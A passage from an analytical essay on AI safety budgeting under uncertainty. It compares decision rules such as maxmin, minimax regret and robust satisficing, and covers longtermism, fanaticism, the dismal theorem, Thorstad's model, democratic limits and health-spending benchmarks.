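| 1 in 10,000 | 262 lives worse |
| Infinite | 363 lives worse |

The last row is the maxmin answer. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin expected utility as the extreme case of their model, where aversion to ambiguity is infinite, much as Arrow described maximin as infinite aversion to risk. A government can therefore be cautious about unknown odds while being less cautious than maxmin requires.

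They also criticise the older rule for mixing up beliefs and attitudes. If one official uses a wide range of probabilities and another uses a narrow one, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the evidence or one is more cautious. In the smooth model, *μ* describes beliefs and *φ* describes caution, so a minister could accept the experts' *μ* and choose *φ* for political reasons.

To use the smooth model, someone must supply *μ*, and an official who can't say how likely a catastrophe is may find it no easier to say how likely each expert is to be right. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a new foundation and study the special case in which the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for an urn, since one can keep drawing balls and putting them back. For a catastrophe that can happen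 only once, no amount of data would show which expert was right, so *μ* remains a matter of judgement.

### Minimax regret

L. J. Savage discussed a different rule in 1951. For each state of the world, the decision maker calculates an option's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available choice in that state. They pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. The economist Manski favours this rule in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) because an option with a small largest regret is close to the best choice in every state. Gan uses it to choose a fixed rule for safety spending by an AI company.

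In the billion-dollar example, regret is the number of deaths that a better choice would have avoided.

| The government buys | Catastrophe whatever it buys | Catastrophe that only this research prevents | No catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 0 | 329,999,600 | 0 | 329,999,600 |
| Safety research | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Research is the better option by a wide margin under minimax regret. The unavoidable catastrophe makes the two options tie under maximin, but it causes no regret because neither option would have helped.

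The result reverses if the government admits a state in which the research causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The regret from research in that state is 330,000,000 lives, while the largest regret from hospital care is still 329,999,600, so the rule selects hospital care by a margin of 400 lives. As with maximin, the choice does not depend on how much more likely success is than disaster.

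A government that has a range of probabilities can do better by comparing expected regrets. An option's expected regret is the largest number of expected deaths it could add, compared with the alternative, at any probability in the range. With *p* between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, this is about 330,000 for hospitals and 360 for research. These figures are almost the same whether the government knows the unavoidable risk or the total risk, because regret depends only on the difference between the options. A government that minimises expected regret therefore chooses research in both cases, whereas maxmin expected utility recommends a different option in each.

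The possibility of backfiring also becomes easier to handle. If the research has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, its largest expected regret rises to about 33,400, roughly a tenth of the hospitals'. The government would switch to hospitals only if the highest plausible chance of causing a catastrophe came within about 2 in a million of the highest plausible chance of preventing one. So officials have to argue about these two upper limits, which is hard but more useful than arguing about whether backfiring is possible.

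One problem with minimax regret is that an option the government doesn't choose can change its decision. Suppose a research project based on a theory about how AI systems fail would save 1,000 people if the theory is right and nobody if it is wrong. A rival project then becomes available that would save 900 people if the theory is wrong and nobody if it is right.

| Programme | Lives saved if theory is right | Lives saved if theory is wrong | Largest regret without the rival | Largest regret with the rival |
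|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | 400 | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Research project | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 900 |
| Rival project | 0 | 900 | – | 1,000 |

Adding the rival makes the government switch its funding from the original research project to the hospitals, even though neither has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason against the regret rule, since how officials divide a policy into options is largely arbitrary. An agency could win money for its own programme by adding proposals it doesn't expect anyone to fund.

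Robert Lempert and his co-authors at RAND defend the regret rule by arguing that decision makers want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives they had. This describes politicians well, but it does more to explain why they would like the rule than why the public should.

### Robust satisficing

Lempert's group developed Robust Decision Making for problems in which analysts can't agree on probabilities. The group simulates many possible futures and looks for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, instead of one that is best in the future it considers most likely. Settling for an option that is good enough in this way is called "satisficing".

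A study of climate policy by David Robalino and Lempert, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, shows the steps. It compares a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two:

1. Robalino and Lempert built a model of how people and firms choose their energy technology.
2. They limited each uncertain input to a plausible range and searched for a manageable sample of futures, which came to 1,611 combinations of inputs.
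3. They identified the five inputs that mattered most to the choice and calculated each policy's regret as those five varied.
4. They looked for conditions under which their preferred policy would fail.

The combined policy did better than the tax alone when people's preferences differed and the new technology either became cheaper with scale or spread as people learned from using it. Analysts can also use the method to come up with new policies. In a flood-protection example in BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, they use early results to think of new wall layouts.

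The method doesn't require a particular rule for the final choice, but Mogensen and Thorstad infer one from its users' recommendations. Let *S*(*f*) be the set of probability distributions under which option *f* has an acceptable expected value, and let *μ* measure the size of that set. Under this rule, the government chooses the option with the largest *μ*(*S*(*f*)). The measure *μ* isn't meant to reflect how likely each distribution is to be right.

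In the billion-dollar example, with a total risk of 1%, the answer depends on what counts as acceptable. The table shows the part of the range for *p* in which each option meets each of two possible standards.

| Acceptable result | Hospital care | Research, if equal steps in *p* count equally | Research, if each tenfold step in *p* counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 350 lives saved | 100% | 99.9% | 74% |
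| At least 1,000 lives saved | 0% | 99.7% | 63% |

Under the lower standard, the money goes to hospitals because they always save 396 people in expectation. Hospitals never meet the higher standard, so under that one the money goes to research. The method doesn't determine which standard is right, and a minister could pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard instead of one based on regret, especially for global catastrophes. They point out that if the climate became too hot for life, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned that no policy could have prevented it. A fixed standard for the danger might require that the total chance of catastrophe not exceed 0.99%. Only research could meet it, and only if *p* is at least 1 in 10,000. A standard for the danger therefore favours research, while a modest standard for the programme's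 own results favours hospitals, the same division as under maxmin expected utility.

Mogensen and Thorstad also compare the rule to an election in which each probability distribution has a vote. Under approval voting, everyone votes for all the candidates they find acceptable, so two similar policies don't split their supporters. Suppose 60% of voters want a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% want only a tax. If everyone had only one vote and two versions of the combined policy stood, its supporters could split evenly, with 30% for each version, and the tax alone would win with 40%. They admit that other voting methods might be better, and that some of them don't need a standard for what is acceptable.

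A more basic difficulty is that measuring a set of probabilities looks like assigning probabilities to probabilities. If it is, the government can multiply each probability by its weight and add the results to get a single probability for each outcome, which is the exact number it said it didn't have. In the table, giving equal weight to equal steps in *p* produces an average chance of about 1 in 2,000, while giving equal weight to each tenfold step produces about 1 in 9,200.

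Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if the evidence supports only a range of distributions, none of them is the true one, so the size of a set isn't the chance that it contains the truth. They aren't sure that this will persuade people. The reply doesn't work for analysts who say that the probabilities exist but are unknown, as many users of the method do. It also fails if the analyst counts states of the world instead of probabilities, since exactly one state is the true one.

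### Which possibilities to admit

All these rules depend on which states or probabilities the government takes seriously. If the total risk is known, raising the lower limit on *p* from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 500,000 changes the maxmin choice from hospitals to research. If the unavoidable risk is known, the choice depends on the upper limit instead. A rule that relies on the limits of a range uses the values officials know least about, since they rarely have better evidence for the limits than for the middle.

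The best reply is that a single probability has the same problem, but less visibly. An official who writes down 1 in 100,000 has rejected every other number, usually without saying why. A published range at least lets critics argue that it should be wider or narrower. But this only supports publishing ranges, and a government could do that and still use expected value to choose.

Officials can also narrow the possibilities they consider by assessing specific projects. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that precaution in AI policy has to count the losses from intervening by mistake as well as those from mistakenly doing nothing, and that the losses from a mistaken intervention depend on the particular intervention. The claim that safety research might cause a catastrophe is too vague to rule out or estimate, but officials can examine how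 a particular project might cause one.

### Changing one's mind over time

Someone who maximises expected value and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule can make a plan and keep to it. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility may abandon a plan, as Ellsberg's urn shows. Suppose they plan to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow", but will hear whether the ball is yellow before placing the bet. If it is yellow, both bets win, so the choice matters only if it isn't. In that case, red has at least a one in three chance and black may have none, so they switch to "red or yellow", even though they knew in advance what they might hear.

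A government could likewise commit to funding a research programme for five years because that looks best under its rule, then cancel the funding after a progress report whose findings it had foreseen as possible. By then it has spent money on staff and equipment instead of on hospitals.

One answer is to choose the whole plan at the start and stick to it. A company can bind itself by contract, but a parliament can usually repeal an earlier parliament's decisions. Another is to enlarge the set of probabilities until plans and later choices agree. For the urn, the enlarged set combines every possible chance that the ball isn't yellow with every possible chance that it is red if it isn't yellow. Red's overall chance then runs from one in nine to certainty, although the person knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The person now prefers "red or yellow" from the start, which removes the inconsistency,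 but only by ignoring that knowledge. The enlarged set also depends on knowing beforehand what kind of news will come and when, which a government can't expect to know about AI.

The inconsistency is a real problem, but it is easy to exaggerate, because governments that don't use ambiguity-averse rules also cancel programmes for foreseeable reasons. Under any of these rules, a government can avoid most of the waste by reviewing its funding at fixed dates and deciding at the start which findings would end it.

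### When to split the budget

Ministers often respond to a hard choice by funding both sides. Whether this is more than a political compromise depends on the decision rule and on what the spending can achieve.

If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, someone who maximises expected value should give everything to the option that does more good per dollar. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, reaches this conclusion for donors in simple cases, and argues that people should not be averse to risk when they choose for others. If returns diminish, the government should split the money, moving it from hospitals to research until the next dollar would save as many lives in either place.

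Maxmin expected utility can favor splitting the money even without diminishing returns, but only if each option does well when the other does badly, as with bets on black and yellow. Hospital care and safety research don't offset each other this way in the billion-dollar example. If the unavoidable risk is known, each dollar moved to research improves the worst case, so research gets all the money. Hospitals get all of it if the total risk is known, because moving money to research then makes the worst case worse.

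Funding two rival approaches to safety research can protect against choosing the wrong one. Suppose exactly one of them works, and $1 billion spent on the right one saves 3,300 lives in expectation. The government knows only that each has a chance of between 10% and 90% of being the right one. Spending the full amount on one approach could save as few as 330 lives in expectation, fewer than the hospitals' 400. Spending half on each saves 1,650 in expectation, whichever is right. Under maxmin expected utility, the government would therefore reject either approach alone but fund both together. The forum post *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a more general result by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal. When ambiguity is high and similar for all options, dividing the money about equally comes close to maximising the lowest expected value. This supports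 a varied research portfolio, but not an equal split between research and hospitals, because the results of hospital care are much better known.

Minimax regret usually leads a planner to split an allocation between the options. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, shows this for a large class of problems in which a planner must assign treatments to similar people without knowing which treatment is better. Giving each treatment to some people avoids the gross error of giving everyone the worse one.

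The same reasoning gives a formula for the budget, if half the money has half the effect. Let *L*_H be the largest regret from spending everything on hospitals and *L*_R the largest regret from spending everything on research. If a share *s* goes to research, the largest regret is (1 − *s*) × *L*_H when research turns out better and *s* × *L*_R when hospitals do. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which gives

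*s* = *L*_H / (*L*_H + *L*_R).

| Possibilities the government admits | Hospitals' part of the $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Three states, no probabilities | About $1,200 |
| Three states, *p* from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 | About $1.1 million |
| Four states, including one where research backfires, no probabilities | About $500 million |

In the top row, the government only nominally splits the budget. In the bottom row, it splits the budget evenly because it gives equal weight to the chance that research prevents a catastrophe and the chance that it causes one. Neither is a good basis for a national budget. The middle row is more reasonable, but its answer still depends mostly on the upper limit of the range.

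The smooth model gives less extreme results. With the two experts described earlier, the best share for research is 100% if *k* is 1 in a million, about 67% if it is 1 in 100,000, and about 7% if it is 1 in 10,000. In the last case, the government would rather fund only hospitals than only research, but giving research about $67 million is better than either. A small budget for a promising but doubtful programme can therefore be a consistent choice for someone who dislikes ambiguity.

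All these splits depend on the effect being proportional to the money spent. Manski's cases often meet this condition, since treating half the patients helps about half as many people. Research may not, because a laboratory might need $1 billion to achieve anything. Giving it $500 million would then achieve nothing and leave $500 million less for patients.

Manski also argues that splitting money among several policies shows over time which one works, so the government can move money towards it. This argument is strong where results appear quickly. It supports splitting money among research approaches more than between research and hospitals, since tests can show that an approach has failed but not how far research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

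## Future generations and very small probabilities

The billion-dollar example so far includes only the 330 million people now living in one country. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent future generations from being born. If their absence counts as a loss, a far smaller chance of preventing the catastrophe would justify the research.

Suppose extinction would prevent 10^15 future lives. The hospitals still save 400 people, so the research has the higher expected value whenever its chance of preventing extinction exceeds 400 / 10^15, or 4 in 10 trillion. The table shows how this break-even probability depends on who is counted, assuming that each future life lasts 100 years.

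| Lives lost | Who is counted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 330 million | The country's present population | 1.2 in a million |
| 8 billion | Everyone alive today | 5 in 100 million |
| 2 trillion | A billion people at a time for 200,000 years | 2 in 10 billion |
| 10^15 | The illustration above | 4 in 10 trillion |
| 10^16 | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 4 in 100 trillion |

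Counting people in other countries can be enough to change the decision, even without counting future generations. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 9 million, which saves an expected 37 people in the country but about 890 in the world. On the worldwide count, the research is a better use of the money than the hospitals.

At a threshold of 4 in 10 trillion, the 400 patients hardly affect the result, which depends almost entirely on whether research lowers or raises the risk of extinction. Nobody could show that a programme's effect is smaller than 4 in 10 trillion, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis is far larger than that. For the same reason, nobody could rule out an equally small harmful effect.

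### The longtermist argument and its premises

Longtermism is the view that many present decisions matter most for their effects on the distant future. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought, unlike most people, that the last 1% of deaths make a bigger difference than the first 99%, because only the third outcome ends human history.

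Bostrom then estimates how many people could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be 10^16 lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. His estimates rise to 10^52 lives if computers can run human minds and people settle other parts of the universe. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

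Greaves and MacAskill note in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that humanity would last another 200,000 years if it survived only as long as a typical mammal species. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper separates the claim about which actions have the best effects from the claim about what people ought to do. A government could accept the first claim and still think it owes its present citizens hospital care.

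The argument depends on several ethical premises. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, identifies four:

1. It is important that people exist in the future.
2. Further periods of human flourishing don't become less valuable as they add up.
3. Future benefits shouldn't be discounted.
4. People should maximise expected value even in a one-off gamble with a low probability and very high stakes.

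Beckstead defends all four premises and concludes that reducing existential risk is probably more urgent than the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries. But many people reject the first premise because they think it is good to make people happy but don't see it as a loss if a happy person is never born. The third premise also makes an enormous difference. A population of a billion people who each live for 100 years has 10 million births a year. At a discount rate of 1%, all future births count for as much as a billion births today, so Bostrom's 10^16 lives count as only 10^9.

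The argument also depends on two factual premises. The spending has to lower the risk of extinction on balance, and humanity has to survive long enough afterwards for the future to be large.

In *The Precipice*, Ord relies less on huge numbers and also argues from the past. He describes humanity as a partnership of some 10,000 generations that no generation should break. Someone can accept this reason for preventing extinction without accepting all of Beckstead's premises.

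### Fanaticism

Critics of Beckstead's fourth premise call it fanatical, because it lets a tiny chance of a vast gain override any ordinary good. Suppose a project has one chance in 10^20 of saving 10^52 lives. Its expected value is 10^32 lives, so a government that maximises expected value would have to fund it even if that meant closing every hospital in the country. Someone else could then win the money by describing a project with the same chance of saving 10^60 lives.

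It is hard to reject such gambles without accepting something else that seems wrong. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a theory of value must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Suppose a government can save 400 people for certain, or instead take a 99% chance of saving 4,000. The gamble seems a good trade. Each further offer again multiplies the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 2,000 such trades, the government has given up the certainty of saving 400 people for a one in 540 million chance of saving an unimaginable number.

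A reckless government accepts every trade, while a timid one at some point refuses a trade that would save ten times as many lives with a slightly lower chance of saving anyone. The only other option is to hold that each gamble is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. These preferences don't rank the options consistently, as a budget requires. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods.

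One way to handle very small probabilities is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. American agencies sometimes do this with small risks of disaster. If the threshold were one in 100 million, a government would not spend even a dollar to remove a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone alive today dies, although removing it would save eight people in expectation.

The result also depends on how officials group their spending. Suppose $1 billion of research has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, and the money is split equally among 1,000 projects. Each project then has about a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. An official who applies a threshold of one in a million to each project rejects them all, while one who applies it to the whole programme counts the programme's full effect.

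It also matters whether the threshold applies to the probability of an AI catastrophe or to the probability that the spending prevents one. Survey respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at several percent, which is not negligible, but the chance that a particular $1 billion prevents one may be one in a million or less. A cut in the risk from 1% to 0.9999% would count if officials ignored only unlikely outcomes, but not if they ignored unlikely effects of their own spending. Ignoring only unlikely outcomes seems more sensible for a government, since most of its work on safety consists of many small contributions.

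*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that a very long future needn't be improbable. It quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. This answers people who call a long future a fantasy, but it doesn't show how likely the money is to make a difference.

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to cap the value of any outcome. If no outcome can be worth more than 10 billion lives, the break-even probability in the billion-dollar example can't fall below 4 in 100 million, however many people might live in the future. The gamble on 10^52 lives then has almost no value. But with this cap, losing everyone alive today and all future generations is at most 25% worse than losing only the 8 billion people alive today. A cap also leads to timidity, because a government near the limit would refuse an enormous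 gain to avoid a slight risk to what it already has. Nobody has a good argument for setting the cap at 10 billion rather than 100 billion or a trillion, and the break-even probability changes with the cap.

### The dismal theorem

Small probabilities can overwhelm a calculation even if nobody counts future generations. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem, the source of his result that the expected cost of climate change can be infinite. He asked how much present consumption a society should give up to be certain of one extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer is

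E[*M*] = *β* × E[*C*^(−*η*)]

where *C* is future consumption as a multiple of today's, *η* is aversion to risk, *β* is a discount factor and E stands for the average over all possibilities. As *C* approaches zero, *C*^(−*η*) grows without limit, because an extra unit is worth more and more to people who have almost nothing. The theorem states that if the distribution of *C* has a fat enough tail of terrible outcomes, then

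E[*M*] = ∞.

Weitzman thought fat tails were natural for dangers people know little about. Someone estimating the spread of possible outcomes from limited data can't rule out that the true spread is much wider than it appears in the data.

An invented example shows how the average becomes infinite. Let *η* be 2 and *β* be 1, and suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 0.25% chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. An extra unit is worth 100 times as much as today in the first case, 10,000 times as much in the second and a million times as much in the third, so these outcomes add 1, 50 and 2,500 to the average. Each outcome is half as likely as the one before, but an extra unit is worth 100 times as much, so the sum grows without limit. In a thin-tailed distribution, the probabilities would eventually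 fall faster than the value of an extra unit rises, and the sum would be finite.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if people are strongly averse to risk, the tail is very fat, and society cannot learn about the danger and act in time. He also rejected the assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If it did, society would pay any price to remove even the tiniest chance of losing everything. But people accept small risks of death for modest gains, such as higher pay for a more dangerous job.

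In a related objection, Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to be unlimited, and that once it has a limit, the expected value is finite even with a fat tail. Depending on where the limit is, a thin-tailed danger can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

Both economists seem right that the infinity comes from the formula rather than from anything known about catastrophes. But removing it doesn't produce a reliable number, because the result depends heavily on how far consumption is allowed to fall. In the invented case, if consumption can't fall below a tenth of today's level, society should give up about 2 units of consumption now for one certain unit later. If it can fall to a hundredth, society should give up 52 units, and if it can fall to a thousandth, about 2,550. Nordhaus's point about learning also helps less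 with AI than with the climate, because temperatures rise over decades, while a dangerous AI system might leave far less time to react.

A government can't use an infinite expected loss to decide how to divide a finite budget. All options that leave some chance of the catastrophe tie, as they do under maximin, and several such dangers would each justify unlimited spending.

If the loss from extinction is very large but finite, an expected-value calculation can at least rank the ways of preventing it. The loss is the same size whatever causes it, so it cancels out, and the best project is the one that removes the most risk per dollar. Counting 10^15 future lives therefore does not favor AI safety research over other work to prevent extinction. The count matters only when comparing such work with something else, such as treating patients.

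### Thorstad's argument that high risk lowers the stakes

People who want more spending to reduce existential risk often say that the risk is high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk weakens the longtermist case. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, preventing extinction in this one probably extends humanity's survival only briefly.

In his simplest model, which comes from Ord, each century of human life has the value *v*, and humanity has the same chance *r* of going extinct in each century. The expected value of the future is

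*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + ...] = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. Suppose a programme removes a tenth of this century's risk, lowering it from 20% to 18%, and does not change the risk in later centuries. The future is then worth 0.82 / 0.2 = 4.1 centuries, a gain of 0.1. If the risk is 2% per century and the programme lowers this century's to 1.8%, the future's worth rises from 49 centuries to 49.1, which is also a gain of 0.1. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is always worth *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century, so removing all of it gains only one century.

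Reducing the risk by a fixed amount, such as one in a million, is worth that amount times *v* / *r*, so it is worth less when the risk is high. If each century has 10 billion lives and the risk stays at 20% per century, the expected future contains 50 billion lives, and the break-even probability in the billion-dollar example is 8 in a billion. That is 20,000 times higher than 4 in 10 trillion, but still about 150 times lower than when only the country's present population counts. Expecting 10^15 future lives would require believing that the risk is only about one in 100,000 per century. On Thorstad's argument, the expected number of future lives is no longer astronomical, but there is still a considerable reason to count later generations.

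He also tries assumptions more favourable to longtermism. If each century is worth more than the last by a fixed amount, removing a tenth of a 20% risk this century is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, it is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If value stays constant, removing a tenth of the risk in every century forever is worth only five-ninths as much as the present century. These gains are much larger when the risk is low. At 0.2% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk under squared growth is worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century.

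Assuming a "time of perils", in which the risk is high for a while and then falls permanently, strengthens the case for reducing risk the most. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
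| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

One passage of the paper gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but Thorstad's formula gives 16. The value is large only if the danger is both short and followed by very low risk. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of death every day. The one whose danger lasts a weekend should try hard to survive, while the one whose danger lasts a year will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

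### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united, but at least two countries already hold over 15% of the world's people and many hold 5%. Uniting the world would give these governments at most about 20 times as many people to protect, and Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by a factor of much more than 20. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 this century, out of a total risk of one in six. A few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a hostile AI that controlled the Earth.

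A more detailed argument uses the economic model in which societies spend more on safety as they grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, add that technological progress can lower the total risk by producing safety technologies. Thorstad objects to an earlier version in which consumption causes the risk, because the dangers that worry people most come from technology. He argues that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. He adds that the result assumes societies spend the right amount on safety, which they may not. Growiec and Prettner point out that if an AI's values are fixed before anyone notices that growth is raising the risk, the AI may never take the measures that would lower it.

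One reply is that the danger from AI may be high for a period and low afterwards, like the risk of capsizing while turning a boat, rather than constant from year to year. If people build very powerful AI and it turns out to be safe, it might even help them manage other dangers. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils. This is a large omission for AI safety budgets, since that argument is probably the most relevant reason to expect the risk to fall.

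Another reply is that a government doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. If it assigns a 1% chance to the best case in the table, worth 160 centuries, and a 99% chance to constant risk, worth 0.1 centuries, the average is 1.7 centuries, or 17 times the value under constant risk. The arithmetic is correct, but the 1% is as hard to justify as any other probability in this field, and most of the value again comes from an unlikely case. Someone who would ignore or cap such cases has no reason to be persuaded.

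Uncertainty about the size of a constant extinction risk also gives more weight to the long future. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks a commonly used estimate of 0.1% per year is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at a risk of 0.1% and 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who finds both equally credible should expect 5,500 years, whereas the average of the two rates would imply only about 1,800. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends Thorstad's model to risks that change over time and to safety work whose effects last for different periods. Every version of the model still depends on future risks, which nobody knows.

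### What democratic governments can impose

Even if the longtermist argument is sound, a democratic government may not be able to act on it. Shulman and Thornley object that the argument "overshoots". If the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction. It could pay scientists large salaries not to work on dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government couldn't adopt and maintain it.

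They would instead have governments fund every measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They expect this to reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would, partly because the most effective measures, such as AI safety work, already pass the test. Further measures also reduce risk by less once others are in place. In their example, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving one of these chances lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

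The test would leave out measures that do little for people alive today, such as refuges in which a small group could survive and rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley propose counting citizens' altruistic willingness to pay for these measures, meaning what people would give to uphold their moral commitments. This has some precedent, since the US Department of Justice has counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American would give $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

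Longtermists could raise this amount by persuading people. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Views on extinction are therefore easy to change, which is encouraging for campaigners but makes it unclear which answer a government should treat as the public's real preference.

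Ord disagreed with much of this in comments on an online version of Shulman and Thornley's chapter. He thinks the ordinary cost-benefit case is too weak to replace the moral one, especially outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people to benefit and, he estimates, values each life about a fifth as highly, so the case for the $400 billion package would be 25 times weaker there. (His estimate for the value of a life uses the chapter's main American figure of $11.8 million. Compared with the $7 million in its cautious calculation, the case is about 13 times weaker.) If Britain alone paid for the $10 billion of AI work and counted only British lives, the research would have to cut the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, instead of 0.0015, to be worth the cost. Thornley replied that less cautious assumptions would strengthen the case and that countries could share the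 cost.

Ord also rejects the word "unacceptable". He argues that voters elect representatives to pursue their ideals as well as their interests, and that people admire leaders who act on a moral cause, such as ending slavery, before the public has fully accepted it. He would call extreme policies infeasible rather than undemocratic. Thornley agrees that campaigning for future people is not undemocratic. He objects to governments going far beyond what citizens would willingly pay, both as a multiple of that amount and in total. His objection would cover halving incomes to cut the risk by one in a million, but not a wasteful $10 million safety rule.

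Ord answers the charge of overshooting by saying that hardly anyone proposes such policies. Longtermists can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still accept limits on what a government may demand of anyone, just as people who value foreigners equally don't conclude that their country must give everything away. Ord doesn't endorse strong longtermism. *The Precipice* recommends raising the world's spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from under a thousandth of a percent of world income, with 1% as a possible later target. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States about 0.13% of GDP a year.

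Thornley accepts that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but he objects that a government can't use them to decide how much a measure must reduce the risk per $1 billion to be worth funding. This is a serious gap for anyone writing a budget, and Ord's 1% target doesn't fill it, because he offers it as a reasonable goal rather than the result of a calculation. Willingness to pay sets a limit in dollars, but people who say they would give $5 a year have probably not considered whether the money would cut the risk of extinction by one in a thousand or one in a billion. Their answer therefore limits what the government may spend without showing that the spending is worthwhile.

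## Comparing AI safety with health, pandemic and climate spending

A government with a fixed budget can't fund every programme that passes a cost-benefit test. It does the most good by ranking programmes by benefit per dollar and funding them in that order until the money runs out.

An invented choice among three programmes shows why the ranking uses benefit per dollar and not the net benefit.

| Programme | Cost | Benefit | Benefit per dollar | Net benefit |
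|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000m | $2,000m | $2.00 | $1,000m |
| B | $500m | $1,250m | $2.50 | $750m |
| C | $500m | $1,100m | $2.20 | $600m |

A has the largest net benefit, but B and C together cost the same as A and bring $2,350 million. The ranking can fail when programmes can only be funded in large amounts. If C didn't exist and the government had no other use for the $500 million left after funding B, it should fund A instead. Most AI safety grants are small enough that this doesn't matter.

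A new programme should replace an existing one only if it does more good per dollar, so the benchmark is the least cost-effective programme that still gets money. Health care is a natural choice for that benchmark because it can absorb very large sums and economists have measured what it achieves.

### What a year of life costs

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's health service on which medicines are worth their price. Its standard limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) until April 2026, when it rose to £25,000 to £35,000. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result, in addition to the 70 or so it approves now. The new limit doesn't apply to NICE's clinical guidelines or its other evaluations.

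A health minister told the House of Lords that the government had agreed to the change as part of a trade deal on pharmaceuticals with the United States (Parallel Parliament, *Prescription Drugs*, 2026). The change was not based on any new finding about the value of health. Shulman and Thornley say that the old British range and the $50,000 per QALY often quoted in America both lack a principled basis. Updating the American figure for inflation and growth since 1995 would alone bring it above $100,000.

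The most a health service will pay for an extra QALY also differs from what it typically spends to produce one. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the British health service was producing an extra QALY for about £13,000. If that is still roughly right, a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY displaces more health than it provides, and £13,000 is the better figure for estimating how much health patients lose when money goes to AI safety instead.

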